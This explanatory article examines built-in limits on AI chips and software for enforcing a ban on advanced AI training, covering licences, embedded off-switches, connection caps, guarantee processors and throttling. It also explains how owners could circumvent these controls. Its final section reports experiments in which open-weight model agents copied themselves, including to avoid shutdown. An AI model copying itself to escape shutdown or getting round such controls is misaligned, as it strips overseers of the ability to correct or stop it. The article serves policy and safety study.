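# Built-in limits on AI chips and software as a way to enforce a ban on AI development, and why such limits tend to be circumvented

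## What would a ban on AI development forbid, and why enforce it through chips?

A built-in limit is a restriction that a chip, its software or an AI model enforces itself, without an inspector present. Several proposals for banning or capping the training of advanced AI include such limits, because equipment that blocks or reports forbidden work would spare governments from constantly watching every data centre. Makers of graphics cards, games consoles, phones and film discs have tried comparable restrictions for decades, and their customers have often found ways round them. Whether the same would happen with AI limits depends partly on what a ban would forbid and what the hardware would have to check.

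### Training, inference and computation

Almost all current AI systems are neural networks, which consist mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs the network on an example, scores the result, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Developers usually begin with pre-training, which gives a model its general abilities, and follow it with post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks or ways of behaving. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone types a question and the computer passes it through the weights, which no longer change.

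Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed. An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models, and policy writers often use one of them, Nvidia's H100, as their unit. It performs 989 trillion operations a second, roughly 10^15, on 16-bit numbers. A single chip would take too long to train a leading model, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster. The chips exchange partial results throughout the run, so the links between them have to be very fast.

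A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report or a ban. Advocates of a ban worry about what a model can do, not how much arithmetic went into it. Their main fear is superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but no inspector can apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model. Nobody can confidently predict those before a training run, but a regulator can count the operations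 the run uses.

Restricting training is also more practical than restricting inference. Once a developer has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, governments must control every machine able to run it, which requires far more invasive measures. Scher and colleagues think it is already too late to prevent the use of existing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

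### How a device checks a rule

A chip starts up with the help of firmware, low-level software that controls the hardware and that the maker can usually update. The maker adds a digital signature to its firmware so that the chip can reject anyone else's. To produce the signature, a short code, the maker combines the firmware file with a secret number called the private key. The chip then uses a matching public key to check that the code came from the key's holder and that nobody has altered the file since. If the check fails, the firmware does not start. A rule in the approved firmware, such as a cap on the number of operations, therefore stays in force as long as nobody can get other firmware to run. Remote attestation lets someone far away, such as a regulator, check what software the chip has loaded. The regulator's server sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a fingerprint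 of its loaded software, uses its own private key, which never leaves the chip, to sign the fingerprint together with the random number, and returns the result. The server compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. The random number stops an operator from replaying an old answer. Most modern phones already have features of this kind, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human*. They accept only approved operating systems, and an owner can disable a stolen phone. These protections work only if the private keys stay private and the approved firmware has no flaw that an attacker can exploit.

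### The case for chips

A ban is hard to enforce through software, which anyone can copy for almost nothing, send across a border and change in a moment. Aguirre compares large amounts of computing hardware to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce, but thinks AI chips are easier to manage because manufacturers can build security mechanisms into them.

Few firms can make these chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, mostly on a production process that perhaps two or three plants can run. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and two or three companies dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Inspectors at these few plants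 could count new chips as they came out. However, Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

AI chips are also easier to control because they are expensive and developers need them in bulk. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and leading developers need thousands. The largest data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The case for enforcing a ban through chips is therefore strong for new production and giant sites, but much weaker for modest clusters that people already own. A limit inside the chip is appealing for those clusters because it would go wherever the chip went.

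### From restricting hardware to capping compute

Proposals to hold back AI by restricting hardware predate today's large models. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), first circulated in 2013, surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. A short section covers hardware restrictions. Anthony Berglas, who expected computers as powerful as human brains in the very near future, wanted governments to outlaw the production of more powerful hardware, reduce the power of new processors and destroy existing ones. The essayist Gwern Branwen made an argument much closer to the modern one: progress in chips depended on a small number of expensive, centralised factories, which nobody could build in secret and which governments could easily regulate.

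Berglas later stopped believing that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI, according to a footnote in the survey that cites personal communication and gives no reasons. Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured some kind of regulation but did not consider giving up the technology altogether a viable proposal. They knew of no general, multi-use technology that humanity had given up for good, and the historical examples that others offered did not persuade them. Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s and China renounced seafaring in the 1400s, but Japan later fought in the Second World War and China now has a navy.

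Several writers in the survey assumed that AGI would need far less infrastructure than nuclear weapons, so a country could pursue it unnoticed. That assumption has held up poorly. A decade later, Aguirre wrote that the only known route to powerful, general AI requires massive computation, which makes hardware controls a much better way to enforce a ban than they seemed in 2013. James Hughes also argued in the survey that outlawing a technology merely moves it to other countries. That objection is as strong as it was, and later authors have mostly answered it by making their proposals international.

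Berglas wanted to get rid of powerful processors. A compute cap is more selective, because it leaves the processors in place and limits how much computation may go into any one model. In March 2025, Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, more than any model had used by then, and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on how fast a finished system may run. Both figures are starting points. Governments would write the caps into law, and hardware controls would back them up. Aguirre expects cheaper chips and better algorithms to make such caps harder to maintain within about a decade.

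### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues set their limit a thousand times lower. Their draft, which MIRI published in November 2025, is a full treaty text in fifteen articles. It would make the United States and China the founding members of its governing council, each with a veto, and would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers have already exceeded that limit many times. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement mentions an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the level at which they expect danger, with a margin because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. They call their numbers best guesses. As a precedent for a limit below the existing maximum, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged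 the naval powers to scrap ships they already had.

A developer would need permission for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before the run, the developer's government would give an international technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only methods from an approved list. The technical body could demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. It could also grant exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving vehicles. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

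The draft separately bans post-training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP on models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Otherwise, a developer could keep improving one of the 50 to 100 such models that already exist.

The limit on chips supports these thresholds. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility, and governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into such facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. According to MIRI, 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory has, and very few individuals own that many. To stop people from dividing a large cluster into small ones on paper, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, are connected by fast links, or work on the same job.

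The chip limit determines how long a cluster would take to reach the training limits. Sixteen chips at 10^15 operations a second each could together perform 1.6 × 10^16 a second if they never stood idle, but chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, the cluster performs 8 × 10^15 a second. At that rate, 10^22 operations take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10^24 take a hundred times as long, about four years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

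| Training compute | Rule in the draft | 16 H100s, 16-bit numbers | 16 H100s, 8-bit numbers | H100s needed to finish in 30 days (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring above this | about 2 weeks | about 1 week | about 8 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training of existing models above this | about 5 months | about 10 weeks | about 80 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training above this | about 4 years | about 2 years | about 770 |

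The limit of 16 chips thus makes a forbidden training run slow but not impossible; Scher and colleagues call it only "somewhat impractical". The limit protects the rule on post-training much less well, since a patient group could reach 10^23 FLOP on an unmonitored cluster within months. As the last column shows, reaching 10^24 FLOP in a month would take about 770 H100s, worth some $24 million at 2025 prices. A company or a small state could easily afford that, and Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could find a site of that size from outside.

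At first, the draft treats built-in limits, meaning chip features that report on or restrict a chip's use, as only one of several possible verification methods, alongside inspectors, cameras, measurements of power use and repeat runs of declared work. One such feature is a remote switch that would let the governing council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. But Scher and colleagues think today's chips are not secure enough to rely on, and consider physically consolidating the chips the only feasible option short of destroying the existing stock. They also argue that built-in checks would not remove the need to know where the chips are, because an owner whose chips nobody has located could decline to install the new firmware. They want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms later, so that more chips can do permitted work with fewer inspections.

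Aguirre is more confident, arguing that large AI chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of a cap and that the security features of phones have generally proved sound. The two positions differ less on the goal than on the engineering question of how well a chip can keep a restriction in place when its owner tries to get around it.

A chip limit, even a perfect one, would be only part of the MIRI plan. The draft would also have governments track new chips from the factory to the data centre and restrict research that makes training cheaper or easier to spread across many sites. It provides for sanctions and, in an extreme case, narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

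### Ban, pause and slowdown in 2026

Political demand for limits on AI has grown, but most recent proposals are milder than a ban. A ban forbids a kind of AI, or training above some size, until further notice. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. MIRI replies that policies often lack political will until they suddenly gain it, and proposes to build up to the treaty in stages. A pause stops development for a time, as a 2023 open letter requested for the largest models. A managed slowdown lets development continue at a controlled rate. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of leading AI companies,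 pursues this aim by asking the US government to support an international effort on technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and later 1,171, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with China. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the technology has benefits,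 and because he believes companies can build it safely. The essay outlines legislation with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all and noted that Amodei's company was winning the AI race. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* do not specify which tools they want. But a slowdown between rivals would also require some way to check what the other side's clusters were computing, so built-in limits are worth studying even if no one agrees to a ban.

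## How could a chip refuse forbidden training?

A chip can only enforce rules about things it can measure, and the thresholds in a ban apply to whole training runs, which no single chip can measure. For example, 770 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, with each chip performing about 1.3 × 10^21 operations. A chip would perform the same number in a month of equally busy inference, so a counter on it could not distinguish the forbidden run from a popular chatbot. Some designs try to get around this problem by rationing a chip's work whatever its purpose, and others by limiting how many chips can work together. The most ambitious design puts a second processor beside the chip to examine the work itself.

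### Licences that run out

The simplest idea is "offline licensing", in which a regulator signs a licence, a small file that allows one chip a certain amount of work. The chip counts its work and stops when it has used up the allowance. It needs no internet connection, because the owner can carry the file to it. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed this in 2024, as did *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS. NVIDIA already licenses data-centre software in a similar way. Staff upload licences by hand to a server that has no link to the company's portal. That system controls access to software but does not limit what a chip computes.

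Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, designed a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. When the chip starts, it checks its memory for an unused licence. The licence must name that chip, carry a higher serial number than any the chip has used before, and bear the regulator's signature. If it does, the chip permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the licence's allowance to a meter. The meter counts down with every clock cycle, the basic tick of a processor. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, roughly a week of work at the clock speeds of recent AI chips. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops working until it finds another valid licence.

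In RAND's slightly milder version, an unlicensed chip would fall back to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari's (2026) survey of such mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that keeps some features of a processor locked until the customer pays for them. At 1% performance, reaching 10^24 FLOP in a month would take about 77,000 H100s instead of 770. That is roughly $2.4 billion of hardware at 2025 prices, so the fallback would stop most groups as effectively as a shutdown.

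Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to switch chips on or off. Enforcing a compute threshold would require counting floating-point operations (FLOP) instead. The H100 already has counters for these, as well as for memory accesses, power and traffic on its links. But engineers built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a limit against a hostile owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger form called compute accounting. The chip would take its readings inside a trusted execution environment, an area designed to protect code and data even from the machine's operator, and sign them with its private key. A regulator could then trust each reading, but would still have to check that the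 owner had reported every chip in the training run.

To record used licences, a chip needs memory that its owner cannot rewrite, and an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. The regulator would therefore have to issue large licences at long intervals, and a stolen chip would keep working until its licence ran out. Owners might also hoard licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators grant new licences only after receiving a signed record from the chip showing that it has used its old ones.

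Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has the security features this scheme needs. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Petrie thought the job would probably be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining, because a licence does not require the chip to recognise what kind of work it is doing. Two years later, Ansari judged that hardware-enforced licences still needed research and development.

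Licences are quick to build because they are simple, but their simplicity also limits their use in a ban. A chip can block an owner who has no licence, but once the regulator has granted a licence, the regulator must find out by other means whether the owner is training a model above the threshold.

### Thousands of off-switches

A firmware licence depends on a few shared components, and an attacker who defeats them can use the whole chip without a licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed repeating the licence check in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block would control a minor but essential function, such as sending packets of data left or right according to their address. If enough blocks stop, the chip's results become useless.

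A block's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. The block produces a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry and, if the signature is genuine, raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the function it controls. Petrie calls this a dead man's switch, because the chip stops unless someone keeps authorising it. The design therefore doesn't rely on an "off" signal, which an authority couldn't reliably send to a smuggled chip in a shielded building with no internet connection.

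The random number prevents anyone from reusing a licence. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block a day for five years, the authority would sign about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a block's next number matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25.

The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add protection against attackers who measure the circuit's power use or disturb its voltage. But blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5% of the chip, so lack of space is unlikely to rule them out.

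Petrie's main argument for the design is that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them, whereas attackers usually need to succeed only once. This is convincing for physical attacks on individual circuits, but less so for a design mistake that all the blocks share or for theft of the signing key, because either could unlock every chip at once. Petrie therefore wants several kinds of block on each chip, separate keys for different batches of chips, and licences that need signatures from more than one party.

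One kind of block uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. Each monthly licence must contain 50 of those bits, which the block picks at random. An eavesdropper who intercepted about 100 licences would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. If the block delays each attempt by one second, trying all 2^25 combinations takes about a year.

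The design mainly targets a secret billion-dollar project that tries to unlock 10,000 or more chips. Enforcing the MIRI limit would mean stopping much smaller projects, since fewer than 800 H100s can reach it in a month. Chipmakers would also have to fit the blocks into already crowded chips, and a faulty block could stop legitimate work. Each chip would have to send out its random numbers regularly, which may worry operators who keep their data centres cut off from the internet to prevent leaks. According to Ansari, nobody had fabricated the design or tested it against physical attacks by April 2026.

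American legislators have been wary of switches like these. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act did not require a kill switch, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and put off performance throttling until after a feasibility study.

### Limits on connecting chips

Large training runs need many chips that exchange data quickly, so a chip could also hinder a forbidden run by blocking fast connections. In RAND's version, the "fixed set", whoever assembles the chips groups them into a pod, and each chip communicates at full speed only with others in its pod. O'Gara and colleagues add that the chips should check for unauthorised changes, such as an extra chip or altered firmware, and stop working if they find any.

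The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, has asked for comments on a proposal to limit traffic outside a pod to less than 1 GB a second. A modern network card carries about 100 GB a second. In standard training, groups of chips must combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, the adjustments total 140 GB. Moving them takes about a second and a half at 100 GB a second but more than two minutes at 1 GB a second, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

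The fixed set suits the MIRI draft better than licences do in one respect. A pod of 16 H100s would match the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters, and its owner could use it without asking permission. The main inconvenience is that chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the owner needs a secure way to replace them.

O'Gara and colleagues therefore also consider an adjustable cap. Each chip would check the cryptographic identity of every chip it communicates with and connect to no more than a set number, which a regulator could raise or lower. But chips and network switches can usually detect only the devices directly connected to them, and may be unable to determine the size of the whole cluster. One solution is to encrypt all traffic between chips and let the regulator control who gets the keys. The H100 has encryption hardware for its connection to the host computer, but the faster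 links between chips would probably need encryption hardware too.

An evader might defeat both versions by compromising only a few devices and using them to carry data between pods. Licences and off-switches don't have this weakness. Training methods that exchange data less often further weaken the speed limit. Ansari rates connection limits inside the chip as speculative and found no published analysis of which speed limit would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate supercomputing.

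### A second processor that examines the work

Licences and connection limits work without checking what a chip is computing. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would check the computation itself. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently breaking the chip, even through sophisticated physical tampering, and that the authorities be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

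*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research funder ARIA, describes how engineers might build such a system. A guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks its work against the rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The guarantee processor could read the chip's memory, which holds the model's weights, or track the instructions the chip runs, its network traffic, performance counters and power use. Combining several of these sources would make the readings harder to fake.

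For the most reliable guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the system doesn't have to rely on the AI chip's own reports. The network card would be a good place for it, because traffic between servers already passes through the card and an outside firm could make a replacement. Petrie and Aarne also want the guarantee processor to spot-check the AI chip's arithmetic. The processor would need about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip to repeat the work of one of that chip's 192 processing units.

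Guarantee processors on different chips could exchange authenticated messages and keep a joint count. Petrie and Aarne's worked example is a verifiable total of the FLOP in a training run across many chips. A compute threshold requires this total, which a meter on a single chip cannot supply. The guarantee processor could halt the chip if the run broke the rules, or sign a certificate if it complied. The developer could show the certificate to a regulator without revealing the model or the data.

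How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the rule is for. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone opened it, which may be enough to verify past work if inspectors visit. To prevent future violations, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that detects an intrusion and permanently disables the chip before anyone can extract its secret keys or alter its rules. CNAS recommends making chips tamper-evident first and working towards tamper-proof designs in later generations. IBM and Private Machines already sell small security modules with the highest rating under the US standard for such devices. Engineers would have to adapt this protection to the size and high heat output of AI chips.

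Firms could introduce parts of flexHEG faster in weaker forms. A firm could retrofit a guarantee processor to chips already in use, although an attacker might find it easier to detach than a built-in one. Firmware could turn existing components into guarantee processors if their manufacturers cooperated. Ordinary software running in a trusted execution environment can produce a credible record of what a chip did, but nothing stops the owner from running other software instead.

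Engineers have so far built something much simpler. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. They wanted the full system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but Ansari reports that nobody had fabricated one by April 2026, so that date now looks unrealistic. Ansari also notes that no published work addresses how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip if all traffic had to pass through it.

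In a companion report that Ansari quotes, Petrie and others are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early ones "may need to compromise on security". That falls well short of the memo's first requirement. They also think fully automatic checks on the chip are unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as a violation of sovereignty.

### Slowing a chip down

A chip could also respond to a violation by slowing down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) describes circuits that slow AI work while a chip is running. The researchers tested the circuits on a detailed software simulation of an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100. They were mainly concerned about an AI system misusing the computer it runs on, and they wanted a milder response than switching off the whole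 chip.

The circuits restrict the chip's access to data. An AI chip keeps recently used data in a cache, because fetching it again from the main memory takes much longer. Each group of processing units also has a small working memory. Ma and Forzani chose four controls from a wider set: shrinking the cache, delaying its responses, limiting how often it responds, and limiting how many parts of the working memory the chip can use at once. They measured the effect on the two stages of running a language model, which first processes the user's prompt and then generates an answer piece by piece.

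| Control, at its strongest setting | Speed lost when processing a prompt | Speed lost when generating an answer | Extra one-bit storage circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Slower cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer responses from the cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Less access to working memory | 63% | 17% | None |

At its strongest setting, each control leaves an eighth of the normal capacity or makes the delay eight times as long. The extra circuits are negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The slowest control to take full effect, the smaller cache, needs about 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. Six other programs, from fields such as graphics and scientific computing, generally lost much less speed than the language models. When Ma and Forzani switched off processing units instead, nearly every program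 slowed down.

Ma and Forzani tested inference, not training. Their results might carry over, because processing a prompt and training both consist largely of big matrix multiplications, but this would need testing. The circuits also do not detect forbidden work, so they need a trigger, such as a signed command from a regulator or a detector on the chip, which Ma and Forzani leave to others.

Above all, Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip. That is reasonable if the adversary is an AI system with access only to software, but a ban has to work against owners who physically have the chip and may have a laboratory. A determined developer could also overcome an intact throttle by using more chips. If an 80% cut did carry over to training, reaching 10^24 FLOP in a month would take about 3,850 H100s (about $120 million of hardware) instead of 770. A throttle would be more useful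 for slowing a suspicious cluster while inspectors investigated it.

### How ready are these mechanisms?

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware in April 2026, three months before the Princeton design appeared. Besides built-in limits, the list includes many other measures, such as inspections and export controls. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because a simple version is further along than a secure one.

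| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, rough monitoring of power use, cloud companies' records, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Registers of chips, location verification by software, limits on cluster size from outside the chip |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FLOP meters on chips, embedded off-switches, flexHEG, hardware-enforced licences |
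| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Connection limits inside chips, training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms an international treaty most needs are the least mature. A domestic regulator can question companies and demand their records, but rival states need evidence that does not depend on trust, which FLOP meters, off-switches and flexHEG are meant to provide. Ansari's ratings include two exceptions, physical inspection and power monitoring, which also suit a treaty well and are available now. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and Ansari acknowledges that secret work at chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

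Ansari relies on Aarne, Fist and Withers, who estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that these would take another 4 years to spread widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne reached a similar estimate for flexHEG, 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allowed 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for frontier AI. Both estimates start when chipmakers begin serious work.

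Chipmakers have little reason to start building in such limits without pressure or a reward. Another CNAS report, published in December 2024, recommended that the US Commerce Department define a set of security features and promise to exempt chips that had them from new export restrictions. Equipment outside the chip might be quicker to introduce. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with serious effort. One such scheme would install verification hardware in data centres and build a data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse sensitive information without exposing it.

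Governments can impose built-in limits most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects this leverage to erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, the hardware for these limits would come into widespread use between late 2031 and early 2034, based on estimates from Aarne, Fist and Withers. Until then, much of the world's AI computing would still run on chips without it.

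## Could the software or the AI model itself refuse, for example to copy itself?

A government that did not want to wait years for new chips could ask for limits in software. These could go in the driver, a program on the host computer that passes work to the chip. The chipmaker writes both the driver and the firmware inside the chip, and could make either refuse certain work, as Nvidia did to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. But the chipmaker could later lift the limit with an update, and the computer's owner can replace the driver unless the chip accepts only signed software.

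Cloud providers, which rent out chips in their own data centres, could build limits into the systems that assign work to those chips. A provider knows which chips a customer is using, so it could add up their operations and stop a job that reaches a compute threshold. Customers cannot change these systems, but the provider can, so a developer with its own data centre can choose its own limits. Companies that offer AI models over the internet also control access by watching for suspicious activity and banning accounts, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a 2026 article from The New York Times. This is how Anthropic discovered that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. But the companies have a vast amount of activity to watch, and they are wary of shutting out legitimate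 users.

Developers could also train the model itself to refuse. During post-training, they show a model thousands of requests it should turn down and adjust its weights until it declines those and similar ones. Anyone who has the weights can adjust them again to undo this training, including the developer, anyone who steals the weights and, if the model is open-weight, anyone who downloads them.

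Self-replication is a useful test of such refusals because people have wanted to forbid it for decades and researchers have now measured it. A model replicates itself when it copies its weights and supporting software to another computer and starts a working copy there without human help. This would undermine a ban, since the authorities can shut down only the copies they find. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that a catastrophically dangerous model with this ability could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down.

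### From nanotechnology to a red line for AI

The idea of a built-in limit on copying comes partly from nanotechnology. In the 1990s, some researchers hoped to build molecular machines that could assemble products atom by atom, and worried about "replicators", machines that could also build copies of themselves. After a workshop in 1999, the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, drew up guidelines for the field. The June 2000 version required that artificial replicators be unable to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

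The guidelines suggested several ways to ensure this. Designers could make a replicator depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They could also give it an expiry date, or encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble the whole plan, which would keep replicators from evolving. The broadcast and the expiry date resemble the chip licences that Petrie later proposed. A trained refusal is weaker than dependence on a vitamin, which would stop a replicator from copying itself whatever its instructions. Once a model stops refusing, it needs only a computer with enough memory to copy itself.

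The Foresight group had doubts about bans, even with better safeguards than a refusal. Its guidelines warned that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. In a later version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most embedded controls, and thought that defence against one might require active monitoring and an "immune system" to find and deactivate rogue machines.

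In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy recount that the roboticist Hans Moravec recommended laws requiring any artificial general intelligence to contain programming that made it safe and subservient to human wishes. They also explain that self-replication became a particular worry because copies and extra computers help with almost any goal, so an AI system might seek them even if nobody had designed it to. But a law like Moravec's restrains only developers who obey it, and Sotala and Yampolskiy stress that making some AI systems safe is not enough if others remain dangerous.

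At a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement proposing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The proposed rule also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability. It is stricter than requiring models to refuse, because a model that could copy itself but always declined would still break it.

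The part about new systems matters because a model can also reproduce without copying its weights. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models could reproduce by training offspring, and that selection improved them over time. But training an offspring is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model, so copying the weights remains the practical route.

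### Can models copy themselves?

A model that can copy itself may never do so unprompted but still comply when someone asks. Researchers therefore have to measure separately whether a model can copy itself, whether it tends to do so unprompted, and whether it refuses when asked.

The best-known claim that AI models can copy themselves came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each to software that made it an agent, a system that can carry out multi-step tasks by running commands on a computer. Both agents managed to copy themselves. They could also do so to avoid being shut down or to create a chain of copies. Earlier evaluations had found no such ability, even though these two models were weaker than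 the leading ones. A follow-up from the Fudan group, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), attributes part of the difference to earlier evaluators testing separate skills, while the Fudan researchers tested the whole task.

The main objection is that the Fudan task left out the hardest part, which is gaining access to another computer. In the follow-up, a smaller Qwen model succeeded 70% of the time, but researchers at Palisade Research later pointed out that the Fudan team had given the agent direct access to the receiving computer. With that access, copying mostly involves moving large files and starting a program. The experiments therefore show that open-weight models can perform the last step of self-replication, but they do not support Pan and colleagues' warning that AI systems could take over more and more devices, form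 a species and collude against humans.

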